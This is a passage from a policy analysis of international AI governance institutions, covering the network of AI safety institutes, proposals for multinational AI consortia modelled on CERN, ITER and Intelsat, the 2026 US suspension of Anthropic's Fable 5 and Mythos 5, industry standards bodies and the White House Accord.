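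A simpler explanation for most of the membership is that the governments that adopted the leaders' declaration at Seoul became the network. The exceptions are Kenya, which joined without having adopted it, and Germany and Italy, which adopted it but took part only through the EU. Affinity between governments had already shaped the Seoul list, and nobody created a procedure for changing it. The founders do not seem to have applied any test to individual applicants.

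Koremenos and colleagues' conjecture about enforcement predicts wide membership where nobody gains by cheating. The network does not fit that prediction well. An institute gains little by secretly departing from a shared testing method, yet the network has stayed at ten members. Their conjecture about uncertainty fits better, since governments that hoped to share sensitive results later had reason to begin with partners whose intentions they knew. But if that was the reason for the small membership, it has had little to do with the network's published work so far, which anyone in Beijing or Delhi can download.

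### Tiers of membership and China

Adan and colleagues proposed three tiers, so that the network could admit more participants without sharing everything with them.

| Tier | Who would qualify | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| Core | Countries with an established institute or equivalent body | Vote, lead working groups, use all shared resources |
| Associate | Countries whose government work on AI safety is at an early stage | Join working groups, use some resources, observe decisions |
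| Observer | Other countries, international organisations, universities, companies | Advise particular working groups or projects |

A small secretariat would organise the work. The countries with the most developed institutes, probably Britain and the United States, would have permanent places in it, and one to three other core members would rotate. The paper suggested funding through voluntary contributions at first, and perhaps later through a formula based on the size of each country's economy.

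The plan would have let useful participants join without a vote. Companies, for instance, could have helped design tests but not set the network's priorities. Working groups with a fixed end date would have let members try out a new partner and quietly drop it if the work went badly. But the entry rule for the core would have been hard to apply to the founders, because Kenya had no institute and the other members would have had to decide whether some other body was equivalent.

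The paper offered two ways to involve China. The Chinese government could become an associate, excluded from votes and the most sensitive exchanges. Britain had set a precedent at the Bletchley summit by inviting Chinese officials to some meetings and not others. Alternatively, Chinese researchers and institutions could take part as observers. The Shanghai AI Lab had built a widely used testing platform and a set of safety tests covering biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Tsinghua University had a centre on international AI governance, and CAICT, a think tank within the industry ministry, ran its own evaluations.

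When Adan and colleagues wrote, China had no official national institute. In February 2025 several leading Chinese institutions, including Tsinghua and the Shanghai AI Lab, presented the China AI Safety and Development Association as the country's counterpart to the institutes abroad. It brought together existing organisations rather than creating a new government laboratory. The lack of access to companies' models that Lee and Hedlin described remains.

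The association gives foreign institutes a point of contact, which makes observer status easier to arrange. Associate status looks less promising now. The Chinese government would have to accept a lower rank than Kenya's in a body whose American member has said it takes part to "counter authoritarian influence". It also has alternatives in WAICO, which it leads, and in its direct dialogue with Washington. A joint project between technical staff, perhaps on testing agents in Mandarin, would require less of both sides.

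### What survived the changes of government

The British and American governments that helped found the network soon left office, Britain's between the Seoul summit and the San Francisco meeting and America's two months after that meeting. In 2025 the British institute replaced "safety" with "security" in its name and dropped bias and free speech from its agenda. That June the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), the commerce secretary told the center to develop guidelines for the security of AI systems and to help industry write voluntary standards.

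American participation in the joint tests declined after the first one. The United States helped lead that test, but the reports on the next two do not list it as a participant. The report on the third names eight partners, though Singapore later counted nine, which would include the United States. The United States became active again in the work on guidance. CAISI hosted the San Diego meeting, and the network's document builds heavily on an American draft, NIST AI 800-2.

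The members' stated purpose has changed more than their work. In 2024 they gave safety as the reason for testing models. The 2026 guidance is for outside evaluators who help businesses and governments adopt AI with confidence, while NIST wants methods that promote innovation and reflect American values. Members can agree on how to grade a model's answers without agreeing on which of these aims matters most. Nardin's idea of practical association fits this fairly well, except that the members' rules are only advice, and members can ignore them without having to claim exceptional circumstances.

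A purpose this narrow was therefore able to survive a change of government in the country with the most frontier developers, though it became even narrower. Adan and colleagues had hoped that the network would work towards agreement on companies' safety frameworks, which set out the precautions developers will take as their models become more capable. The guidance on automated tests is a much smaller achievement.

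Olson expected the member with the largest stake to do more than its share, which is only partly true of the network. Britain, which has the best-funded institute, has done a great deal. But Singapore, which has no comparable AI industry, led all or large parts of two of the three exercises, while the United States did less after 2024. A small country may value the reputation and contacts it gains from running a test. Olson would have counted these as a separate benefit for the member that does the work.

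### How far evaluators share standards of evidence

The political scientist Peter Haas called groups of experts who influence governments across borders "epistemic communities". In a 1992 article he defined them by four things their members share: values, beliefs about what causes a problem, standards for judging evidence, and a practical aim. His best-known case was pollution in the Mediterranean, where governments that gave ecologists official posts tended to adopt stronger controls. The appointments may not have caused the stronger controls, because a government that already wanted cleaner water would be more likely to appoint ecologists.

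The institutes' staff share many standards of evidence. When the three teams in the first test disagreed about mathematics scores, they shared their code with one another and accepted what they found. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight principles that members had agreed on by February 2026. For example, evaluators should state their purpose before testing, report enough detail for others to repeat the work, and include estimates of uncertainty.

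The institutes agree less about the causes of harm. One of the five questions left open was whether evaluations should rest on a "risk model", an account of how the ability being measured could lead to harm. Without one, two institutes can agree that a model solved 60 percent of a set of hacking puzzles and still disagree about whether that is dangerous. Another open question was how to test a whole AI system, with its tools and instructions, rather than the model alone. The institutes' directors discussed this at length in San Diego, according to Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026).

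The governments' statements differ on values and practical aims, and the technical staff have published little that would show whether their own views differ too. The evaluators can fairly be said to share methods, but that is only part of what Haas meant by an epistemic community.

That community is also larger than the network. The guidance refers readers to METR, an independent group that tests AI agents, the research organisation RAND, and university researchers. Chinese evaluators might accept most of the eight principles, so they could still belong to the community even if their government is kept out of the network.

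### Money, access and legal powers

Members differ greatly in what they can do on their own. CAISI has about a sixth of the British institute's funding, according to Lee and Hedlin's figures, although American companies build most frontier models. Canada gave its institute C$50 million over five years, or about US$7 million a year.

An institute's access to AI models is only loosely related to its funding. In 2024 the British and American institutes had the most developed relations with companies. Adan and colleagues thought that companies cooperated with those two governments largely because they were located in those countries and could be pressured by them. The network has no territory and can't exert such pressure. A well-funded institute elsewhere may not get access to a model until it is on sale.

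The European Union is the exception because its AI Act lets the European Commission demand information about general-purpose models, evaluate them, and fine their providers. The Commission can also require a provider to restrict or withdraw a model that poses a serious risk. No other member of the network has comparable powers over frontier developers.

The network itself can't make a company hand over a model, delay a release or fix a fault. It can't make its own members follow the guidance, or check whether a government has hidden a bad result. Adan and colleagues wanted it to stay out of the question of how much risk is acceptable, since that depends more on values than on evidence.

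The network's methods can still become legally binding through a member's law. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already requires evaluations to be reproducible and their results to hold outside the laboratory, which are also aims of the network's guidance. If the Commission found that a developer's tests didn't meet these requirements, it could use its powers under the AI Act. British evaluators who found the same fault could warn the developer and other governments, but the developer would decide whether to release the model.

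## International consortia for research and development

An institute that cannot make a company hand over a model could instead join other institutes in a laboratory that has its own computers and researchers. Governments have pooled money for particle accelerators, a fusion reactor and communications satellites. Several authors want them to do the same for frontier AI but disagree about whether the laboratory should study the most capable systems or build them.

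### Studying safety or building frontier systems

A safety consortium looks for ways to make AI systems reliable and hard to misuse, while a development consortium builds frontier systems and so creates the danger that safety researchers are trying to reduce. If a safety consortium fails, its members mostly lose money, but failure at a development consortium may mean that a spy steals a dangerous model or that the staff lose control of one.

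In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) describe one body for safety research and another that could build frontier systems. Their AI Safety Project would give leading researchers computing power, engineers and access to companies' models. They expect the American and British governments, AI companies and civil society groups to start it, and want membership to widen later so that the project's research influences developers around the world. The project would publish its safety findings. It could also license commercially valuable inventions cheaply to members, giving governments a reason to fund research whose main results they could read for free.

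Ho and colleagues propose a Frontier AI Collaborative that would buy or build advanced AI and supply it to countries underserved by private companies. It might fund models that work in neglected languages, or negotiate prices as Gavi does for vaccines. More speculatively, founders could offer membership to states in return for stricter regulation, and use the Collaborative's systems to repair weaknesses in power grids and other infrastructure. Because a system that can find those weaknesses can also help an attacker, Ho and colleagues suggest that the Collaborative may have to exclude states likely to use AI for non-peaceful ends. That test would be awkward to apply, since the armed forces of most plausible founders already use AI.

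Safety research can also make systems more capable. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, give the example of a method that achieves the same capability with a smaller model, which should be easier to control. A developer could apply the method to the largest models to make them much more powerful. Even a consortium that never trains a frontier model therefore needs someone to review its results before publication.

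### CERN, ITER and Intelsat

Proposals for AI consortia mostly borrow from three earlier projects.

| | CERN | ITER | Intelsat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Particle physics | Show that fusion power is feasible | Run a worldwide communications satellite system |
| Entry | Unanimous vote of the members | Unanimous vote of the council | Founded by the US and chosen allies, later open to members of the International Telecommunication Union |
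| Voting | One vote per member | Weighted by contribution if consensus fails | Weighted by use of the system |
| Outsiders | Associate members, observers and cooperation agreements | Technical cooperation agreements | Could join, with a cap on newcomers' votes |
| Outcome | Still running; found the Higgs boson in 2012 | Unfinished; research due to start in 2034 | Worldwide coverage by 1969; privatised in 2001 |

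CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) rules out military work and requires the laboratory to publish its results. Members contribute in proportion to national income. They must take part in at least one basic programme but can stay out of others, and they generally pay for and vote on only the programmes they have joined. A member that falls too far behind with its payments loses its vote. A state that joins late pays extra towards equipment already bought, which reduces the other members' contributions.

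CERN has grown even though any member can veto an applicant. CERN's *Member States* lists 25 members and 11 associates, with Japan and the United States as observers. The Council introduced associate membership in 2010, according to CERN Courier. Chile became an associate in April 2026 and can send representatives to the Council and two of its committees (CERN, 2026).

CERN also works with non-members under agreements that normally run for five years and renew automatically unless one side objects. In December 2023 the CERN Council decided to let its agreements with Russia and Belarus lapse (CERN, 2023). Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024) reports that work with Russian institutes ended in November 2024, except with one nuclear-physics laboratory. Because the agreements had an end date, the members could end cooperation without expelling anyone.

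ITER is an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France. Its members are China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States. The EU contributes about 45 percent of the construction cost and the others about 9 percent each, mostly in components rather than money. Each member wanted its own industry to learn how to make the parts, so several members supply sections of the same machine. Because each member places its own contracts, ITER's managers cannot easily switch to another supplier when a part is late.

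In 2006 ITER's founders expected the first experiments in 2016. The 2024 schedule puts the start of research in 2034 and the first use of real fusion fuel in 2039. In-kind contributions caused only part of the delay, along with the pandemic and the novelty of the engineering. But in 2022 ITER had to plan repairs to sections of its vacuum vessel whose edges did not fit together as designed, the sort of problem one would expect when several suppliers build one machine. In-kind contributions do hold members together. Russia has stayed in ITER since it invaded Ukraine, probably in part because the other members needed its components.

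An AI consortium modelled on ITER might have one member supply the chips, another the electricity and a third the data centre. A delay of several years would harm the consortium more than it harmed ITER, because the chips would be obsolete by the time they were used.

Intelsat got started much faster than ITER. According to *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), a study by the research organisation Forethought, the United States created a company called COMSAT in 1962 to set up a global satellite system with other countries. In 1964 the United States signed interim agreements with European states, Canada, Japan and Australia, and the first satellite went up in 1965. Members invested capital, paid to use the system and received a return. Their companies won contracts in proportion to the members' investments only if they could match competitors on price and quality,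 so Intelsat avoided ITER's procurement problems.

The United States began with 60.1 percent of the votes. The founders capped newcomers' votes at 17 percent to keep the American share from falling below 50.5 percent. (Reducing 60.1 percent by 17 percent gives 49.9, so the starting share was probably nearer 61.) Important decisions needed the American votes plus another 12.5 percent. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5 percent between them, so at least one European state had to agree. After 60 days of deadlock, the additional votes needed for decisions on matters such as budgets and launches fell to 8.5 percent, so the Europeans could no longer block them.

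The allies accepted these terms partly because the United States had promised to renegotiate. The permanent agreements of 1973 capped the American vote at 40 percent and took management away from COMSAT. Competition later forced Intelsat to cut its prices in rich countries, and its rules against price discrimination extended the cuts to poor countries. By 2001 the rich members no longer supported this arrangement, and they privatised Intelsat. Intelsat had done what its founders wanted, but a body meant to control a dangerous technology would need to outlast its members' commercial interest.

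### Proposals to build frontier AI together

The usual argument for a development consortium is cost. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expected the price of a frontier training run to rise from between $10 million and $100 million to between $10 billion and $100 billion within a decade. The computers would cost roughly ten times as much as the run. CERN's members pooled their money for a similar reason, because accelerators had become too expensive for small countries. But large companies have been willing to pay for AI, so governments that funded a consortium would mainly be buying control over it.

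Belfield proposes a partnership of the United States, allied democracies and leading AI companies. He compares it with the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies share costs and have different levels of access. He rejects CERN as a template because frontier AI has far more military value than particle physics. The partnership would begin with a pilot model and, if that went well, expand and gradually take over the remaining private and national projects. Allies might have to join his proposed chip agreement before they could join the partnership.

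He ranks a private, a national and an allied project on seven qualities. The allied project comes first on five of them, including safety and legitimacy, second on security and last on feasibility. The rankings are his own judgement. Feasibility should count for more than a seventh of the comparison, because a project that never starts has none of the other qualities. He also admits the F-35 programme is notorious for running late and over budget.

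Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis would go much further and give their consortium, MAGIC, a world monopoly on developing artificial general intelligence (AGI). Its members would make cloud companies block everyone else's training runs above a compute limit. The 2023 paper suggests a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. Belfield's figure for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March of that year, is twenty times that limit. MAGIC would start with models no more capable than existing ones and make them more capable only after proving them safe. The paper leaves aside whether governments would agree to this.

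*Taking control* (2023) also gives MAGIC the task of preventing others from developing advanced AI illegally. The organisation that held the monopoly would then help to police its potential challengers. A separate inspectorate would have less reason to exaggerate the danger of a competitor or to overlook the consortium's own mistakes.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts Intelsat's rules to AI. Its author calls the plan a work in progress and expects many details to be wrong. The founders would be the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which share intelligence) and four countries important to chipmaking: Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea. China could join later. The project would hire one or more companies to build AGI, and members would need its permission to train a model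 with more than 10²⁷ FLOP. Countries that obeyed the limit without joining would get a share of the profits and access to some models, while those that broke it would lose all AI-related trade.

Each founder could shut down the project's data centres. If the technology allowed it, the founders would also divide the encrypted model weights among themselves, so that two-thirds of them had to agree before anyone could use the weights. These safeguards are meant to stop the United States from seizing the system, and they would matter more than a vote if it tried.

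*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* proposes leaving development with companies and encouraging people around the world to buy their shares. It argues that this approach is more practical if AGI arrives soon. The European Future AI Initiative, the consortium closest to starting work, has no American member.

### A vote in a consortium of five

Suppose five states form a consortium and get one vote for each billion dollars they invest. State A has 40 votes, B has 20, C has 18, D has 12 and E has 10. A decision needs at least two-thirds of the 100 votes, which means 67, so opponents can block it with 34.

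A can block any decision alone. B and C can block one together, as can any three of the four smaller members. A sixth state, F, then joins and invests $25 billion, bringing the total to 125 votes. A decision now needs 84 votes, and opponents need 42 to block it.

| Opponents | Their votes | Could block before F joined | Can block now |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | Yes | No |
| B and C | 38 | Yes | No |
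| C, D and E | 40 | Yes | No |
| B, D and E | 42 | Yes | Yes |
| A and E | 50 | Yes | Yes |
| F and C | 43 | – | Yes |

No member has given up any votes, but A has lost its veto because the other five can now outvote it by 85 to 40. A can still block a decision with any one other member, and F can do so with B or C. According to club theory, A should weigh F's money against the extra crowding, but A also has to consider losing its veto. It could have kept the veto by limiting newcomers to a total of fewer than 20 votes, much as Intelsat's cap protected the United States.

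CERN gives each member one vote, however little it pays, so nine of its 25 members can block a decision that needs a two-thirds majority. Under the same rule, two members could block such a decision in a consortium of five, and three could in a consortium of six.

A gap in the voting rules of Forethought's 2026 plan could let the United States take major decisions alone. The United States would hold 52 percent of the equity and the other founders 15 percent between them. The plan reserves 10 percent for countries that obey the training limit and puts the remaining 23 percent up for sale. Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, which the United States would have by itself. Major ones, such as releasing a model, need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders. But the draft treaty attached to the plan omits the requirement for the founders' consent, and it lets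 companies buy equity without votes. If companies bought the whole 23 percent and their shares did not count towards the total, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5 percent, which is just over two-thirds.

### Access, rivals and secrecy

A safety consortium needs models to study, and companies have good reasons not to share them. Visiting researchers could copy a model's weights, or learn enough about its design to help a competitor. Ho and colleagues, several of whom worked for Google DeepMind or OpenAI, reply that the consortium could restrict its membership and control what each researcher sees. Many safety tests need only the access that a paying customer has. Researchers who study a model's inner workings need the weights, but they can often use an older model.

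That reply holds for much useful research, but not for studying a dangerous behaviour that first appears in the newest model. A development consortium would have its own new models, but governments that want only safety research would do better to require companies by law to give access to theirs, as the EU already can. Ho and colleagues also worry that a consortium would draw safety researchers away from the companies that most need them, and suggest letting researchers work for both.

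Another objection is that an allied project would provoke a rival one. If the Chinese government saw the United States and its allies pooling their chips and researchers, it might well expand its own efforts or threaten the project. Belfield replies that China would have less to fear from an allied project than from a purely American one, because it is hard to prepare an attack in secret when several governments and companies are involved. The members would also have to tell one another about planned training runs, and could pass some of that information to Beijing.

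The rest of his plan weakens the argument about surprise, because the computers are in the United States and the US government makes the final decisions after consulting the others. An ally that objected could leave but could not stop anything. If they worked, Forethought's shutdown switches and divided weights would be more reassuring.

Intelsat's history is weak evidence that a rival to an international AI consortium would stay small. Intersputnik, the competitor that the Soviet Union founded in 1971, did stay small. But Forethought points out that the Soviet Union was behind in the technology and had little need for an international system, because most of its long-distance communications were domestic. China has much stronger reasons to want frontier AI.

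Secrecy is the hardest problem for a consortium that wants many members. CERN can admit almost anyone to its experiments because it publishes the results, whereas a frontier AI laboratory would have to hide its most important work. Hausenloy and colleagues would let every country join the ban on outside development but admit only a few carefully vetted researchers to the laboratory. They cite the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak, as evidence that large projects can keep secrets. The public did not find out about the project, but spies inside it, such as Klaus Fuchs, passed bomb designs to the Soviet Union.

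Dividing members in this way is sensible, but most of them would be giving up their own frontier AI in return for benefits from a laboratory they could not inspect. They would have to take its word that a model was safe, or that there were no profits yet to share. The consortium could let them appoint a few inspectors with full access, who would report on whether it was keeping its promises without revealing how its models work. Each inspector would increase the risk of a leak, but without any inspectors, a government outside the laboratory would have little reason to keep forgoing its own frontier AI.

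## Companies with global reach as members, subjects and models

Companies hold most frontier AI. They keep the model weights on servers they control and employ the people who understand them. A consortium can let inspectors into its own laboratory, but this does not give them access to anyone else's. An international body could apply its rules to these companies or admit them as members. Its founders might also model it on multinational companies, which get people from many countries to cooperate regardless of their beliefs.

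### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On the evening of 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. As the law professor Alan Rozenshtein explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), Anthropic had no reliable way to sort its users by nationality, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone.

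The government feared that people could get around Fable's safeguards and use the model for cyberattacks. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) replied that the demonstration the company had reviewed found only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. Commerce lifted the order on 30 June, after 18 days. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) notes that neither side detailed the technical changes behind the reversal, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge who was right.

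The Commerce Department had used an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies one company that it now needs a licence to export something. The department can send such letters without consulting the public first, and had previously used them to block sales of advanced chips to China. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this letter the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

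The order's legal basis was doubtful. American rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country, which probably covers handing over a model's weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that ordinary use is different, because users see only the model's answers, not its weights or code. Commerce could answer that a rival can copy a model through distillation, which means training another model on huge numbers of its answers. The essay replies that engineers can also work out source code from finished software, yet the rules don't treat giving a foreigner finished software as this kind of export.

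A customer sued on 23 June, and Commerce withdrew the order a week later. The models were down in the meantime, despite the legal doubts.

R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* claims that export controls work only where there is a physical chokepoint. The speed of the shutdown suggests that a company can also be a chokepoint if it runs the model on servers it controls. The claim holds better for open models, because a letter to the developer cannot remove weights that people have already downloaded.

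The American government could do this because Anthropic is an American company. Other governments have different powers over the same company.

| Government | What it controls | What it can order | What stays out of its reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home state of the company | Headquarters, executives, most of the staff and weights | A worldwide halt | Copies of open weights |
| State that hosts a data centre | The building, its electricity and its servers | A halt at that site | The same model running elsewhere |
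| Large market, such as the EU | Permission to sell | Information, tests, fines, withdrawal from its market | Sales in other markets |
| Small market with no developer | Local networks and users | Blocking the service | The model itself and the people who built it |

An international body therefore needs the home state's cooperation to stop a dangerous model everywhere, and may need it even to run a test. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, but an order against all foreign nationals would, on its face, shut out British testers too. On 26 June Commerce partly relaxed the order. The change let named entities and their foreign employees use Mythos 5, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. Press reports described these entities as American. Founders of an international body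 planning to test American models with foreign staff should ask Washington for a standing licence before they start.

Governments can also get what they want from companies without issuing an order. OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the US government's request. The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that Anthropic agreed to work with the government on standards and releases for future models, and to report malicious activity. Another country that wanted the same commitments from Anthropic would have to negotiate for them.

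### What companies require of each other

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded in 2023, is the clearest example of a body with a capability test for membership. None of the intergovernmental bodies compared earlier really uses such a test. According to the Forum's *Membership* page in 2024, applicants must provide evidence that they can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. They must also publish guidelines for managing the risks, support outside evaluations, and have safety reviews that could delay or suspend a model. Members promise to take part in the Forum's work and fund it for at least three years.

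The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* defines a frontier model as one that outperforms every model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months. If the best of those older models scores 70 on a set of tests, a new model that scores 71 qualifies, even if the leading companies' latest models score 90. As the latest models age, the threshold rises without anyone having to renegotiate it, so it doesn't go out of date as a fixed threshold would. The drawback is that the definition groups together companies with quite different levels of risk.

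Member companies pay for the Forum through fees, and their representatives sit on its board. Its staff and members work on biological, cyber and nuclear risks, on the security of AI systems, and on companies' safety frameworks. They publish briefs and technical reports, run a fund for safety research and share information. Like the network of safety institutes, the Forum gives advice, and each company decides for itself whether to release a model.

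The information sharing also shows that safety and business can be hard to separate. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reported that these three members were using the Forum to detect Chinese competitors distilling their models. A copied model might lack the original's safeguards against, say, helping someone make a pathogen. It might also take customers from the original's developer, and American officials estimate that unauthorised distillation costs billions of dollars a year in lost profit. Weber observed that groups which restrict entry to maintain quality usually have a second motive, and here detecting distillation serves both safety and business. A better test of the Forum's commitment to safety would be whether members share information when doing so costs them money, such as details of an accident in their own laboratory.

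Companies are less selective about who joins when they need a common technical standard. In February 2026 the Agentic AI Foundation (2026), which develops open protocols for AI agents, had 146 members, including JPMorgan Chase, Hitachi and the Chinese company Huawei. By October it had more than 300. Koremenos and colleagues would have expected a technical standards body to have a wide membership.

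### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives came from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* adds that the heads of Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD attended but did not sign. The one-page text has four commitments:

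1. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment, particularly for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and makes sure that they do not hack into systems unintentionally.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all this and receives reports from the internal team and the auditor.

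The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it also doesn't create a common auditor or specify one method of testing. Two companies could both keep their promises and still produce audits that nobody can compare. A company that chooses and pays its own auditor can also look for a lenient one, as banks did with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. The signatories did agree to meet regularly to develop standards, which might later become law.

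Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have been planning their own standards body. According to Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), the idea came from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and the body would be modelled on FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September that the three companies hoped to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight.

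The planned body would lack much of what makes the US Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) effective, and an AI company that disliked one of its rulings could leave. FINRA is private, but brokers who deal with the public generally have to join it, and it can fine them or bar them from the industry. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its decisions.

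Companies that write rules together may write them to disadvantage other competitors. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that ask for exemptions from competition law and warned that such requests could look like "moat digging", according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). Smaller developers complained in August that leading companies had discussed rules for frontier models with officials at the White House while the government kept those rules private, according to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026).

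Companies sign broad commitments more readily than specific ones. The ten Dumfries House Principles, which the Ditchley Foundation drafted after a meeting with King Charles III, took about two months to negotiate. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft among the signatories. The text gives developers and deployers "proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms", but The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) notes that its backers did not design it to shape future regulation. Microsoft signed these principles and the Paris Call, a 2018 declaration on security in cyberspace, but not the White House Accord, which includes specific audits. Microsoft's reasons are not public, and one case is weak evidence, but its choices are consistent with companies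 finding general promises less burdensome.

### A vote, an advisory seat or a duty to open the door

An international body that needs what companies know does not have to make them full members. Older organisations offer three models.

| Companies' position | Precedent | What the body gains | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote | International Labour Organization (ILO) | Rules that companies have helped to write and can carry out | Companies vote down rules that cost them money |
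| Advisory seat | Business committee at the OECD | Technical objections while a rule is still a draft | Companies tell the body only what helps them |
| Duty to give access, without a vote | IAEA inspections of nuclear plants | Facts that a company would rather keep to itself | Companies do the legal minimum |

Each member state of the ILO sends four delegates, two for the government, one for employers and one for workers, who vote separately. A new labour convention needs two-thirds of the votes cast. If every delegate votes, employers have a quarter of the total, so they cannot block a convention without help from some governments or workers. Founders of an AI body who want to give companies votes could use the same two-thirds threshold and keep the companies' share below a third.

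The ILO gives votes to workers' representatives as well as employers'. AI has no equally obvious counterpart to a trade union. The people a model might harm include hospital patients, bank customers and anyone who could catch an engineered disease, and nobody represents them as a group. Giving votes to companies but not to these people would therefore distort an AI body more than employers' votes distort the ILO.

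Advisory seats are easier to defend, because engineers know things that officials don't. If a proposed rule required companies to keep every prompt for five years, for example, an engineer could explain that thieves would target the stored prompts. But a company can exaggerate a rule's drawbacks, and officials who have never run a frontier model will struggle to tell when it does. They could ask a competitor, though all the developers may share an interest in exaggerating.

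A duty to give access lets the body's own staff check what companies claim. Under the IAEA's system, the state promises to accept inspections and makes the operator of a nuclear plant let the inspectors in, without the plant's owner having to join the agency. Members of an AI body could similarly pass laws requiring companies to give its testers access to models, logs and staff. Each company could challenge an intrusive request but would have no vote on the findings.

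This is the best of the three for judging whether a model is safe to release, and it works well alongside advisory seats for discussing how to write the rules. It is also the hardest to set up, because the United States would have to pass such a law to cover the companies that matter most. Until then, the only substitute is voluntary agreements like the ones that gave British testers early access, which a company can end if it dislikes a test result.

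### Why firms give orders

Running an international body like a company is appealing because companies get a great deal done. In *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), the British economist Ronald Coase asked why companies exist when people could buy each task from each other on the market. He answered that using the market has costs, because somebody has to find out the prices, negotiate and write a contract for each exchange.

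A firm replaces many of those contracts with one. The employee accepts a wage and agrees to follow the employer's directions within limits, and the employer fills in the details later. If ten specialists each contracted with all the others, they would need 45 contracts, but if each signed with one employer, they would need only ten. But managers of a large firm make more mistakes and lose track of what is going on, so Coase expected a firm to grow only until organising one more transaction inside it cost as much as buying it outside.

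People don't need to share a culture to work in the same firm. Around 1970, IBM collected more than 100,000 questionnaires from its staff around the world. The Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede analysed them in *Culture's Consequences* (1980) and found that employees in similar jobs answered differently from country to country on questions such as whether they were afraid to disagree with their managers. Critics objected that IBM's staff did not represent whole nations. Even if so, IBM is a useful example for the founders of an international body, because its staff made computers together despite these differences.

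Some of Coase's reasoning also applies to states. Ten governments that share test results through one secretariat need ten agreements, rather than the 45 needed to link every pair. They can also leave details to be settled later, as an employment contract does. Under the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, a two-thirds majority can tighten the limits on chemicals that the treaty already covers, and the change binds the countries that voted against it.

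An employer can dismiss a worker who refuses to follow instructions, but nobody can dismiss a member state, such as France, that refuses to comply. Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz, two American economists, argued in 1972 that employers have less authority than Coase supposed. They reasoned that an employer can stop paying a worker or sue, just as a customer can stop buying from a grocer or sue. If they were right, an international body that can expel a member is not so different from a firm.

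The economist Oliver Hart and colleagues later identified a difference that Alchian and Demsetz had missed, which is that workers who leave a factory must leave the machines behind because the firm owns them. A state that leaves an international body keeps its territory, companies and data centres. The body can therefore direct its members roughly as a firm directs its staff only if it owns something they need and cannot easily replace, such as a computing cluster or the weights of a shared model.

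A body can always have this kind of authority over the people it employs. The UN Charter forbids its staff to take instructions from any government, and a testing body could adopt the same rule. Its directors could then send an engineer from Kenya and one from Korea to examine a model together, even if their governments were in a dispute.

### SWIFT and the Iranian banks

The Society for Worldwide Interbank Financial Telecommunication (SWIFT) owns a messaging network that nearly every bank needs. Its task is narrow: it carries the messages in which one bank instructs another to pay, but it doesn't hold or move the money. In 1973, 239 banks from 15 countries founded it as a cooperative under Belgian law to replace telex messages, which were slow and error-prone. Its members own it, with shares that depend on how much they use it, and it takes no interest in their beliefs. More than 11,000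 institutions in over 200 countries and territories now use it.

For decades SWIFT presented itself as neutral. By early 2012 the United States and the European Union were trying to force Iran to limit its nuclear programme, and a US Senate committee had approved a bill that threatened SWIFT with sanctions. In March the EU prohibited companies from providing financial messaging to Iranian banks on its sanctions list. SWIFT is a Belgian company, so it had to obey. On 17 March it disconnected about 30 banks, a step its chief executive called "extraordinary and unprecedented".

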